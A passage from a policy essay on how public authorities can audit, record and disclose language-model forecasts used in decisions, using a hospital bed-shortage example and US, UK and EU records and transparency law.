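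But nobody can see why the language model chose a multiplier of 2. The method replaces one opaque number with several, and a model that already tends towards 30% might pick multipliers that lead there. Cao and colleagues had another language model review the multipliers for share prices after the outcomes were known. It rated 73% as having the right direction and 66% as a suitable size, with far more too strong than too weak. The forecaster also left out relevant news. On 22 April, reports of a ceasefire with Iran drove a broad rise in share prices, but only about half of that day's forecasts counted the ceasefire as a factor, although it often appeared in the forecaster's own search summary. An auditor can find such an omission because the list of factors is explicit.

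### May an official leave the thinking to someone else?

Some lawyers would object to the board adopting a machine's reasons even if the reasons were excellent. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, argues that many decisions require a responsible person to think about the arguments, and that nobody can delegate this duty to software. His main example is a plan in Nevada to have Google's AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, which would cut the time from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would check and sign each ruling. If the referee signs carelessly, a court may be unable to correct a factual mistake because it has to defer to the referee's findings.

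Pasquale relies on an Australian case from the 1990s, *Tickner v Chapman*. A minister had to consider submissions about a site that Aboriginal women held sacred, but he relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to know for himself what the submissions said. Staff could help him find the facts and arguments, but he could not simply accept the staff's view of their worth. Justice Kiefel wrote that a minister who reads only a summary of the submissions considers "someone else's view of them". Pasquale accepts that no minister can read every page, but thinks ministers need to consider the main arguments themselves.

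The decision in *Tickner* depended on a statute that required the minister to consider the submissions, so it doesn't impose a general duty to redo expert work. A health board can surely accept an estimate of 30% from a forecaster it has tested, as it would from an epidemiologist. But if the law required the board to consider patients' objections, and a language model summarised them, answered them and wrote the decision for the board to sign, that decision would be open to challenge under *Tickner*'s reasoning. Pasquale also argues that AI lacks the experience needed to understand how a refusal affects someone. That lack of experience matters far more in deciding whether people in pain should wait than in counting beds.

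The legal scholar Adam Samaha is more tolerant of rubber-stamping in his article *Rubber Stamps*. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, explains that the term means one actor's approval of another's work without serious independent thought. The site calls the practice pervasive. One of its examples is DOGE, which needed bodies with real authority to approve its cuts. In passages that Pasquale quotes, Samaha says rubber-stamping can be a way to get good decisions at a tolerable cost, or to cope with too much work. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, quotes his view that the charge of rubber-stamping covers "both damaging and respect-worthy conduct" and that the law leaves room for both.

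He is right about routine work. A hospital manager who rethinks the A&E forecast every morning will waste time and may make the rota worse. But when a minister signs an epidemiologist's advice without reading it, at least the epidemiologist has thought about it, and MPs can question her. If a board signs a model's forecast and its reasons for acting, perhaps nobody has thought about the decision. The board could do its thinking earlier, by testing the forecaster in October and agreeing to cancel operations if the forecast is above 20%, unless something unusual comes up. It could then reasonably approve the cancellation quickly in January.

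Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone thought about a decision. Samaha considers "thoughtfulness audits" but doubts them, because rubber-stamping is hard to define and prove, checks cost money, and the courts that object to rubber-stamping often can't impose such checks.

### Don't people make up their reasons too?

Defenders of machine rationales can reply that officials also decide first and find reasons later, and psychologists have good evidence for this. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. A well-written human explanation is also a weak guide to accuracy. *Measuring Judgment Quality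 in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared the reasoning in people's written rationales with the accuracy of more than 55,000 forecasts and found correlations no higher than 0.19.

The law partly accepts this, since American courts judge an agency by its stated reasons and rarely look behind them. So a model's explanation can't be disqualified merely because the model wrote it after reaching its number. A model is also easier to check than a person in one respect, because an analyst can repeat the removal test as often as she likes.

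The reply does not show that a model's rationale can replace an official's reasons. When a director writes that she cancelled operations because of staff sickness, a court can hold her to that reason, and if equally high sickness leads to a different decision next winter, patients can ask why. Her reason commits the authority even if she thought of it after making the decision. A model's explanation commits nobody until someone with authority adopts it, and the next version of the model may produce a different explanation.

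The board can therefore use the paragraph as a draft if it checks the facts and removes any claims it can't support about what drove the forecast. It could say that the model gave 30%, that events the model had rated near 30% in past winters had happened about that often, that staff had confirmed the admissions and sickness figures, and that the board considered an overfull hospital worse than a month's delay. The board could defend all of this without knowing why the model gave 30% rather than 25%.

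## What must be kept so that a forecast can be audited later?

The board can say in January that its model gave 30%, but an auditor investigating the cancelled operations in June will want evidence. Her most basic aim may be to prove what the forecaster gave and when, so that nobody can revise the figure once the outcome is known. She may also want to score the forecast, which requires little more than the question, the probability, the date, the model version and the outcome. Finally, she may want to rerun the forecaster to see whether it still gives 30%. This requires the most material, and it may be impossible however good the records are.

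### Why a forecast may be impossible to repeat

Most authorities would use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that providers regularly update the model's internal settings, the way it splits up text, its default instructions and the software that runs it. Providers may also put a new version behind the same model name without announcing it, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). Some offer dated versions that they promise not to alter, but they eventually retire them.

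An unchanged model can also give different answers to the same prompt. It chooses each piece of text using probabilities, usually with some deliberate randomness. Users can turn that randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, but *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, still produced different outputs about a quarter of the time at that setting. One cause is rounding, which varies with the order in which computers add numbers. The provider's computers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects that order. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such effects hardly matter when a piece of text has a probability near 0 or 1, but are significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

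These differences can change a forecast. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran a forecaster built on a small model twice on the same questions, and its probabilities differed by 6 percentage points on average, even though each was already the median of five answers. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for each of 6,075 forecasts three times and found that about 96% of the variance came from differences between the cases rather than between the repeats. Because variance is a squared quantity, the remaining 4% means that repeats varied about a fifth as much as the forecasts as a whole. If an authority's forecasts typically differed from their average by 25 percentage points, repeats of the same forecast would typically differ from their own average by about 5.

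Searching the web makes a forecast even harder to repeat. Pages change or disappear, and a search repeated months later will also find news published after the original forecast. Filtering by publication date is unreliable. Lu and Zhang used news articles that a crawler had collected in 2024 and 2025, but the dates on the articles ranged from 1995 to 2029. They relied instead on the time the crawler had saved each article. An authority should likewise save its own copies and record when it saved them.

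In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 software-engineering studies that had used OpenAI models and published their materials. They could run only five, and fully reproduced none. The other 13 failed because their code or data was too incomplete to use, so poor record-keeping stopped more of these attempts than changes to the models did.

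An authority can avoid much of this difficulty by running a downloadable model on its own computers and keeping a copy. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes software that makes a model produce the same output every time it is given the same input. With a hosted model, the auditor can only run the current version many times on the saved documents and see whether December's forecast of 30% is a normal answer. This check is worth doing, but a different result wouldn't prove that anyone had lied about the original forecast.

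### A record for the hospital forecast

The forecast record is the stored question, time, system version, inputs, outputs and use of a forecast. For the health authority it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the authority's hospitals have more patients than staffed beds on at least three days between 5 January and 1 February? |
| Resolution rule | Use the 8 a.m. count in the bed-management system. Void if the authority cancels planned operations. |
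| Time | First run started at 09:14 on 12 December, last run ended at 10:02 |
| Model and settings | Dated model version, temperature, search tool, and a rule to average ten runs |
| Prompt | Full text, including the vendor's standing instructions |
| Documents | A copy of every web page and internal file the system retrieved, with the time of retrieval |
| All runs | 18%, 21%, 24%, 25%, 27%, 28%, 30%, 33%, 37%, 55% |
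| Stated rationale | Full text from each run |
| Human edits | Analyst deleted the claim that staff sickness drove the forecast, after a test failed to support it |
| Shown to the board | "About 30%. Single runs ranged from 18% to 55%." |
| Decision | Board cancelled January's operations on 15 December, using a threshold of 20%. Director signed. |
| Outcome | Void. Patients outnumbered staffed beds on one day. |

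The resolution rule needs care because the decision affects the outcome. The forecast assumed the planned operations would go ahead in January. Once the board cancelled them, a quiet month could mean that the forecast was too high or that the cancellations worked. Scoring a quiet month as a "no" would make a good forecaster look alarmist. The authority could also ask for the probability that emergency admissions will pass a certain number and score that answer whatever the board decides, since cancelling hip replacements has little effect on emergency admissions.

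The contract should cover access to the prompt, because vendors often treat their standing instructions as a trade secret. If the vendor won't hand them over, it could leave a copy with a third party for an auditor to inspect. The authority should also record exactly what the board saw, since the briefing may leave out forecast runs that the analyst knew about.

### Asking ten times and reporting once

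Suppose a director wants the operations to go ahead. She runs the forecaster ten times and gets an average of 30%, but one run gives 18%, which is under the threshold. She tells the board that the forecaster gave 18%, and she can produce that run as evidence without falsifying anything.

How easily she could do this depends on how much single runs vary, and published Brier scores allow a rough estimate. If single runs have variance σ² around the forecaster's long-run average, the average of *n* runs has variance σ²/*n*. Averaging should therefore lower the expected Brier score by

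σ² × (1 − 1/*n*).

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) lowered the score of a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 from 0.1517 to 0.1417 by averaging ten runs. Assuming the first figure comes from single runs, σ² is about 0.0100/0.9, or 0.011, so the standard deviation between runs, σ, is about 10 percentage points. *CHAIN* (2026) averaged five forecasts from DeepSeek-V3 and reports a smaller drop, from 0.2347 to 0.2307, which implies a standard deviation of about 7 points. Some systems vary much less. The most consistent model in Andrews and Sarkar's tests rarely changed its answer.

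If the long-run average is 30% and single runs follow a bell curve around it, the director's chances are:

| Standard deviation of single runs | Chance that one run is below 20% | Chance that at least one of ten is below 20% | Average lowest of ten | Average highest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2% | 21% | 22% | 38% |
| 7 points | 8% | 55% | 19% | 41% |
| 10 points | 16% | 82% | 15% | 45% |

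If a forecast's runs have a standard deviation of 7 points, someone who runs it ten times and reports the result she prefers has a better than even chance of getting a number that lets the operations go ahead. A colleague who wanted to cancel them could report about 41% from the same ten runs. An auditor who sees only the reported run can't tell that it was selected, but one who sees all ten can tell immediately.

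Selective reporting would also distort the track record. If directors always reported the lowest of ten runs, the reported forecasts would average 19% for events that happen 30% of the time, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the forecaster was badly calibrated.

The authority can prevent this by fixing the number of runs and the way of combining them before it requests a forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose developers sampled 50 forecasts per question, found little benefit from more than a handful, and settled on ten. Averaging ten runs cuts a standard deviation of 7 points to about 2, so chance alone would almost never bring a true 30% below the threshold. *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) reports a similar gain in stability from taking the median of five runs for numerical forecasts. In a policy for its staff, the US Department of the Interior (2026) warns that a stable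 answer can still be wrong.

The software must save every run automatically, before anyone sees the result. Otherwise, even if the number of runs is fixed, the director can repeat the whole batch or reword the question until she likes the answer. If a run is discarded for a good reason, such as a search tool crashing halfway, the record should still include it and give the reason.

### Showing that nobody changed the record

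A cryptographic hash works like a fingerprint for a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same file gets the same string. Changing "30%" to "19%" in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

An official who alters the file can also calculate a new hash to match it. To guard against this, the authority sends the original hash on 12 December to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both digitally. In June the auditor calculates the file's hash herself. If it matches the one the service signed, the file existed in exactly that form on 12 December. Under EU law, a timestamp from an officially approved service is presumed accurate unless someone shows otherwise.

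The service receives only the forecast's hash. But if the file contained just the question and a whole-number percentage, an outsider who knew the question could hash all 101 possible versions and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the file prevents that.

A timestamp can't show that the record is complete. An authority's director could timestamp ten separate files and produce only the one she likes. To prevent this, the authority can record the runs as a chain of entries, each of which includes the hash of the one before. If someone removes the fourth entry, the hash in the fifth won't match the third.

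Such a chain is central to a design that Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, proposed in January 2026. It has three layers:

- **Capture.** Small programs attached to an organisation's existing software write an entry when a new model version goes live, when someone changes a prompt or when the system answers a request. Staff add their own entries for approvals and for exceptions to the rules, with a name and a reason.
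- **Store.** The entries go into a log that people can add to but can't edit without breaking the chain.
- **Use.** An auditor checks the chain and then picks out, for example, everything that happened to one system in December.

In the hospital case, the log might show that the vendor switched to a new model version on 3 December, after the authority had finished its tests, and who agreed to continue anyway. Ojewale and colleagues built a working demonstration in Python. They stress that a trail shows the order of events but not what caused them.

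A person who controls the whole log could still rebuild the chain from scratch or cut off its latest entries, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest anchoring the chain to an outside timestamping service. The log also cannot contain a run that the director made on her own phone. The auditor could compare the number of runs in the log with the vendor's bills, but that would reveal only missing runs made on the authority's account.

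The design would need some changes for forecasting. To protect privacy, the demonstration stores hashes of requests and answers, plus an optional short preview, and the design leaves the full text to separate internal logs. If someone deletes those logs, the text can't be recovered from the hashes. The standard fields also don't include an outcome. But each sector can add requirements, so a forecasting version could block a run until someone has entered the question and the resolution rule.

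### What the law requires

The US Federal Records Act requires agencies to keep adequate records of their decisions. According to the National Archives' August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI tool doesn't automatically create a federal record. Much depends on whether the agency relied on the output in a decision, shared it or saved it in its own systems. If the federal health department based its bed rule on a 30% forecast, the forecast in the briefing would almost certainly be a record.

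An agency may not have to keep the unreported runs, because the National Archives considers query results that an agency never acts on likely not to be records. A lawyer could argue that an official who compared ten answers and chose one had relied on all ten, but each agency makes that judgement for itself. Even if the runs are records, they might count as "intermediary" ones, which an agency may destroy once it has used them to create another record, such as the briefing. The guidance may therefore allow an agency to delete the runs that would expose selective reporting. Ramzanali and Mullins argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (2026) that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI use.

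Other bodies have different rules on what to keep. King County, the local government for the Seattle area, treats prompts and results as public records when they concern county business. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* tells agencies to decide, according to risk, which outputs, prompts, inputs and sources to keep. Dille (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that separate rules cover the US president and that two senior House Democrats are pressing for records of his chatbot use.

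A recommendation from a federal advisory body would do little to help people audit policy forecasts. Recommendation 2026-1, in the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (February 2026), advises agencies to make relevant records available to people involved in individual proceedings. If the health department fined a hospital for breaking the bed rule, the hospital could cite the recommendation when asking for the forecast record. But the recommendation excludes rulemaking, doesn't mention AI and doesn't specify which records an agency must keep.

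In Britain, the Public Records Act 1958 covers central government and most NHS bodies. Under an official code, they should manage their records and explain why they keep or destroy them. These rules apply to forecasts used for general policy as well as those about individual patients. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the information regulator (the ICO), adds that when staff use AI for work, freedom-of-information law covers both the prompts and the output. It says authorities should move official material from the AI tool into their own records system, with set retention periods.

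Freedom-of-information law covers only information an authority still holds. It doesn't require anyone to save a forecast run, and the duties under the Public Records Act are hard to enforce. In 2022 the High Court rejected a challenge to ministers' use of messaging apps that automatically deleted their messages.

The EU's AI Act has the most specific rules. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years. Like the Act's right to an explanation, these duties may eventually cover the waiting-list score but almost certainly not the regional bed forecast. Six months would also be too short for many policy forecasts. An authority that asks in 2026 whether a disease will spread by 2029 should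 keep the record until well after it can check the answer.

### Cost, confidentiality and candour

Storage is cheap. Ten runs that each read 200 web pages, at 50 kilobytes of text per page, need about 100 megabytes, less than many phone videos. Staff time costs more, because someone has to write a proper resolution rule and look up the outcome later. No government could do that for every question its employees put to a chatbot. The US government alone had over 3.4 million AI users in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*.

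It is sensible to keep full records only for forecasts that reach a decision-maker. Nobody knows at the time of a run whether its forecast will reach one, so the software should save all runs for, say, a year. If any run appears in a briefing, the software should keep every run on that question for longer.

A full record may contain patient data, copyrighted articles or a question that would cause a diplomatic row if published, such as whether an ally's government will fall by June. The authority should still keep the record, but it can restrict who sees it. A timestamped hash lets the authority prove years later what it had on file without publishing the record now. Personal data is harder to keep because data-protection law may require the authority to delete it. The authority can avoid most of that problem by giving the forecaster only regional totals.

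Officials could plausibly stop asking awkward questions if they expect an inquiry to read them, though there is little evidence on how strong this effect would be for AI records. The National Archives already treats rough notes that nobody circulates or relies on as outside the records rules. That exemption makes sense for a person's half-formed thoughts, but not for the tenth run of a forecasting model, because saving the output doesn't make the model's forecasts more cautious.

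The prompts are more sensitive because people write them. An official who types "the minister is desperate to avoid cancellations" would not want that published. Yet such remarks can change the forecast, so the auditor needs to see them. The authority could give staff a standard form for forecasting questions, with no space for such remarks, and let them work through their thoughts elsewhere. Some staff may use a private account instead, or not ask for a forecast at all. Automatic logging can't prevent that, but a board can refuse to consider any forecast without a record.

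## Who has to be told that a machine forecast was used?

Outsiders can't use even a perfect forecast record if they don't know that there was a forecast. Suppose an official at a health department asks a general-purpose chatbot a single question: how likely is an epidemic wave to overfill hospitals in January? The chatbot answers 30%, she writes "we estimate a risk of about 30%" in a briefing, and the department acts on it. Readers of the briefing would not guess that the figure came from a machine. Legislators, auditors, judges, regulators and the public have different powers to find out, but most of those powers were designed for permanent systems, not for a single question.

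### Public registers

US federal agencies have one of the broadest duties to tell the public. A 2022 law requires each agency to keep an inventory of its current and planned AI uses, according to Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the consumer group Public Citizen. FedScoop reports a total of 2,133 uses for 2024.

The White House budget office (OMB) decides which uses of AI agencies have to report. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which AI is used, for example, to "enhance decision making", and OMB tells agencies to include a use when in doubt. Taken literally, this definition covers the 30% forecast.

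In practice, the forecast would probably not appear in the inventory. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting briefings and summarising long reports. If the official asked the chatbot to draft the whole briefing and the draft included the 30% figure, the department would only have to confirm that its staff draft documents with AI. The people who compile the inventory also probably think of a use case as a tool, and may never hear about a single question to a chatbot.

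Agencies must report each "high-impact" use of AI individually. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the 2025 OMB memo that sets the current rules, defines a use as high-impact when an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. A forecast that led to a binding rule on hospital beds might qualify. But each agency classifies its own uses, and *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that an inspector general told the Small Business Administration to classify its high-impact uses better. Even a complete entry has no field for the forecast question, the probability or the decision. A reader could learn from it that the department uses a chatbot to forecast epidemics, but not that the rule was based on a forecast of 30%.

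The public inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems. Other agencies may withhold anything the law lets them keep secret, but OMB forbids withholding it merely to avoid embarrassment. FedScoop noticed that the FBI's use of Amazon's image-recognition software was in the 2023 inventory but missing from the 2024 one. OMB now requires agencies to list a discontinued use as "retired" for one more year.

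Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which is mandatory for departments under government policy but not statute, requires them to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. Each record describes a tool, so the format suits a permanent system like the A&E forecasting tool but not a single question to a chatbot. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* draws on the British records and on similar German and Swiss registers. It found these records and registers useful for identifying specific tools but of limited help in showing how those tools influence decisions.

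### Parliaments and auditors

Legislators can ask, but they tend to get a general answer if the question is general. In April 2026 an MP asked whether the UK defence ministry had used AI to help draft legislation or policy in the past 12 months. The Ministry of Defence (2026) replied that officials may use approved AI tools for both and remain responsible for the result, but it didn't say whether they had used them. The ministry may not have known, because a freedom-of-information request later showed that it does not centrally track AI use in policy documents (Thomas, November 2026).

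In Germany, members of the opposition party Die Linke have repeatedly put written questions to the government about its use of AI. According to AlgorithmWatch, the government's reply to their October 2025 inquiry mostly referred them to material it had already published. Irish departments go further than most by forbidding staff to use AI to generate answers to parliament or the press, according to Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*. But that rule covers only how answers are written, so a department could follow it without telling a member of parliament that a machine forecast had influenced the policy she asked about.

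An MP would do better to ask about a specific decision: "Did ministers see a probability from any AI system before the department cancelled January's operations?" A description of departmental policy is much less likely to pass as an answer to that question. In the United States, a congressional committee can also subpoena the relevant papers, though usually only with the majority party's support.

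Some answers need checking by someone with access to the files. In June 2025, an MP asked how the defence ministry makes sure that AI-generated intelligence is reproducible. The minister replied that assessments using AI meet the same standards of rigour and "auditability" as any others (Ministry of Defence, *Armed Forces*, 2025), a claim that only an auditor with security clearance could test.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has a legal right to most agency records and can sue for them. Its October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, covers the Defense Department, which the public inventory leaves out. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February. GAO found that the office in charge of AI had trouble with staffing and coordination across the department. It recommended that the office define who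 does what in its forum on responsible AI and how often the forum should meet.

The audit examined how the department manages AI and would not have found an individual forecast. The Defense Department employs more than two million people, so 378 can't be a count of the questions they have asked chatbots. To find the 30%, an auditor would have to start from the decision, request every paper behind it and ask where each number came from. GAO has the power to do that but can't do it for every decision.

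### Courts

A judge can order an authority to hand over documents, but only after someone has sued. In British judicial review, the authority also has a "duty of candour", which means it must explain fully and accurately how it reached the decision. A health department that relied on a chatbot's forecast should therefore disclose it even if the claimant didn't ask. Few other disclosure duties so clearly cover a single chatbot answer. But the department's lawyers can disclose the forecast only if they know about it, and they won't learn of it from a briefing that reads "we estimate".

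US agencies compile the record that courts review, and they normally leave out internal deliberations. An agency that cites a model to support a rule must publish the model's assumptions, but a chatbot answer that only officials saw could stay out of the record.

### What requests for official records have revealed

Freedom-of-information law lets anyone ask for a forecast without suing first. The British information regulator, the ICO, advises that if an AI tool stores past conversations, the authority must search them when a request covers them. It also advises that information isn't exempt just because it is inaccurate, so a department could not refuse to release a forecast that gave a wave a 5% chance merely because the wave came. If the department refuses anyway, the ICO can order it to release the forecast, subject to appeal.

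No US regulator has that power over federal agencies, so a requester who is refused must go to court. The chat may be gone by then, because the National Archives treats AI that staff use for "personal convenience" as exempt from record-keeping rules, according to FedScoop.

In the best-known successful British request, made in January 2025, someone asked for the entire ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology at first refused. Its *Response* (2025) explained that his account mixed personal and official conversations, and that separating them in the exported data would exceed the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours of work. The department suggested asking instead for a plain-text copy of only the official conversations.

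In March the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology released seven prompts and their answers. Kyle had asked which podcasts to appear on and which had the most listeners, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, what "digital inclusion" meant (twice), and how to explain antimatter and "quantum" simply. None of the prompts asked for a forecast, and the release would have been of little use for scoring one because the plain text had no dates or model versions. The full export included a separate file of data about his use of the chatbot, which the cheaper request left out. An official account used only for work would have avoided the problem.

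The British government then rejected requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious", according to AlgorithmWatch. The group also asked German ministries for the prompts that three politicians had written in their official roles. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in that role. But he had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. The research ministry gave a similar reply about its minister, Dorothee Bär. AlgorithmWatch's *Summary* of the project reports that the chancellor's office had still not answered a request sent in January 2026.

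The digital ministry's reply could be accurate if Wildberger used chatbots only for private or party matters, but that is hard to believe given one or two hours of use a day. His case shows a gap in these laws, which cover official information but let the authority make the first decision about what is official. None of these requests uncovered a forecast behind a policy, but they uncovered so little information overall that this is weak evidence that no such forecasts exist.

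### The questions for a US agency

Members of the public can also ask while an agency is still making a rule. In 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, proposed a rule that would make some civil servants easier to dismiss. The policy group Governing for Impact used the public comment period to ask about AI. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, lists what it wanted to know:

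- whether OPM had used AI in making the rule, and how
- which product it had used, and how it had chosen it
- how it had bought the product
- whether anyone had fine-tuned the product (trained it further) for a particular purpose
- what kinds of data the product had been trained on
- what prompts or other inputs staff had given it
- what outputs it had produced
- how staff had used them
- how staff had checked them
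- how OPM had complied with data-security and privacy requirements
- whether people outside the agency had developed, modified, provided access to or used AI for the rule.

Ascher wrote soon after sending the comment and reports no reply. He concedes that the law may not require agencies to disclose every use of AI, but thinks they probably owe a reasoned response to a comment that makes a legal case for disclosure. An agency that ignores such a comment gives its opponents an extra argument in court, so submitting one is worth trying. This works only for decisions open to comment.

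The prompt matters because its details can change the answer. AlgorithmWatch gave chatbots the kind of prompt that officials might write and varied the details. In one case, a chatbot reversed its answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported when the politician the user was addressing changed from a member of Germany's centre-left SPD to one of the centre-right CDU. The effect did not appear every time, but nobody could detect it from the answer alone. For a forecast, it would also help to ask how many times staff ran it and how the system has scored on similar questions.

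### What authorities may keep secret

Both countries protect internal deliberation because officials are likely to give franker advice in private. For up to 25 years, US agencies may withhold documents that formed part of the discussion before a decision. But the protection is meant for opinions and advice, and a calculation is not clearly either. In 2020 a federal appeals court ordered the EPA to release the core of a computer model that estimates how carmakers could meet emission limits and at what cost, because the core did not reflect officials' subjective views.

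By that reasoning, an agency would have a better case for withholding the official's prompt, which might show what she was worried about, than for withholding the 30% forecast. A court could still treat the forecast as part of the advice, especially if she had chosen it from several runs.

British departments may withhold information about policy that they are still developing if secrecy serves the public interest better than disclosure. Once the government has decided on the policy, statistical information that it used as background loses this protection. A figure from the A&E tool would surely count as statistical. It is less clear whether a chatbot's 30% is a statistic or an opinion expressed as a number. If a department defends the policy by calling the forecast "data", it should not be able to withhold the forecast on the grounds that it is an opinion.

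National security is a stronger ground for secrecy. In 2024 Britain used AI to help analyse more than 8,000 responses to its Strategic Defence Review. According to Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed* (2024), the review's staff refused to name the program, its owner or the value of the contract. They cited exemptions for defence, commercial interests and information due for later publication, but disclosed that the system ran in an isolated cloud.

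One reason not to name a product is that an adversary who knows which model processes the submissions can write submissions designed to mislead it. Machine forecasters have the same weakness, since a planted news article can shift their probabilities. During a crisis, this is a good reason not to tell the public which system produced a forecast of war. It does not justify hiding the forecast from auditors and legislators with security clearance, or keeping the system's name secret forever.

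### Ordinary purchase terms

An authority can't disclose what its supplier hasn't told it. In *FAR from the APA*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem blame this lack of information on Part 12 of the US government's purchasing rules, under which agencies buy most commercial software. This route, which a 1994 law created to make buying faster, gives agencies roughly the same terms as other customers, who don't normally see training data, a model's internal settings or the supplier's audit logs. An agency can ask for more, but the supplier can refuse.

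Goodwin and Salem's example is SweetREX, a tool that an economics undergraduate developed for DOGE to help cut regulations. It runs mainly on Google's Gemini. SweetREX reviewed more than a thousand sections of the US housing department's regulations, and staff who disagreed with its recommendations had to justify their disagreement in writing. Goodwin and Salem doubt that the department could ever explain how the underlying model was trained. They want agencies to buy AI for such decisions under Part 15, a slower purchasing process that lets agencies negotiate their own terms.

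The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, tried another solution in March 2026 when it proposed contract terms for AI. Technology companies objected that the terms were vague and threatened their intellectual property. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that AI terms would take effect on 19 October, with some of the changes industry groups had requested.

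Part 12 is a smaller obstacle for forecasts than Goodwin and Salem suggest. The agency writes the question and receives the answer, so it can publish both unless the contract forbids it. It mainly needs the supplier to disclose the date on which the training data ends (so that tests on past events are fair), give notice of new versions, and allow it to publish test results. These requests are modest, and some suppliers already publish the end date and notices of new versions. Access to training data matters more for tools that rank people than for forecasts.

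### How much should an authority disclose?

If officials had to disclose every use of AI, including spelling corrections, the important cases would be hard to find. In their CRAFT principles, Fourie and colleagues propose that disclosure should increase as the model's role moves from wording to substance. They base this on legitimacy, which they think depends on people being able to understand how a policy came about. Plagiarism is not their reason, because they regard a language model as a tool and not an author whose work someone could steal.

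The health board could apply the principle like this:

| What the model did | What the board could publish |
|---|---|
| Corrected the grammar of a briefing | A general notice that staff use AI for editing |
| Gave a forecast that the board saw, but no plausible figure would have changed the decision | One sentence that names the forecast and the system |
| Gave a forecast on which the decision depended | The question, the probability, the range of the runs, the system version, its track record and the board's threshold |

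The CRAFT principle would cover a chatbot forecast that OMB's list misses. OMB sorts common uses by task, so it treats an AI-drafted briefing as routine whatever the briefing contains. Under the CRAFT principle, AI has contributed to the substance if its draft introduces a new probability.

If disclosure depends on how much the forecast mattered, somebody has to judge its influence, and the officials who know best have reasons to play it down. They may also be unaware of it, because a number seen early in a discussion can shape people's later estimates. It would be safer for the board to disclose every machine forecast that reached it, and to use the degree of influence only to decide how much detail to give. A threshold written down in advance also helps. If the board had agreed to cancel operations above 20%, it can't plausibly claim that a forecast of 30% made no difference.

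Fourie and colleagues add that disclosure supports legitimacy only if the authority has already followed their other four principles. A notice that "AI assisted this decision" does not improve a decision based on an untested forecaster.

### Does disclosure lower trust?

Officials who disclose that they used a machine forecast may be trusted less. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments in which people judged professors, analysts, investment funds and others who did or did not disclose that they had used AI. Those who disclosed it were consistently trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory and however they worded it. The researchers traced the loss of trust to a feeling that the work was less legitimate. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who thought the technology was accurate. Trust fell even further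 when someone else revealed the use of AI.

That last result gives officials a reason to disclose only if exposure is likely. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in an official by 10 points on some scale, and exposure lowers it by 15. If she cares only about her reputation, she does better by hiding the forecast unless the chance of exposure is above two in three. Given the refusals and gaps described above, the chance of exposure for one question to a chatbot must be far lower. Self-interest therefore won't reliably lead officials to disclose.

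The experiments are a weaker argument against requiring disclosure. They measured perceived legitimacy, while Fourie and colleagues are concerned with whether people can understand and question a policy. If a board relied on a chatbot that nobody had tested, the public ought to trust the decision less. The experiments also did not test what happens when a minister publishes a forecast together with the forecaster's track record.

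In a study of journalism, *Or They Could Just Not Use It?* (2024), Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found that readers trusted news less when it was labelled as produced by AI, but that listing the article's sources largely removed this effect. This evidence is only suggestive, because news stories are not epidemic forecasts, but it favours the fuller disclosure in the last row of the table over a bare label, which may reduce trust in the board without giving anyone the means to check its decision.

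## Do officials check machine forecasts, and does the public accept them?

Disclosure helps outsiders check a forecast, but the officials who receive it have the first chance to notice a mistake. Researchers have described three ways officials can misuse a forecast.

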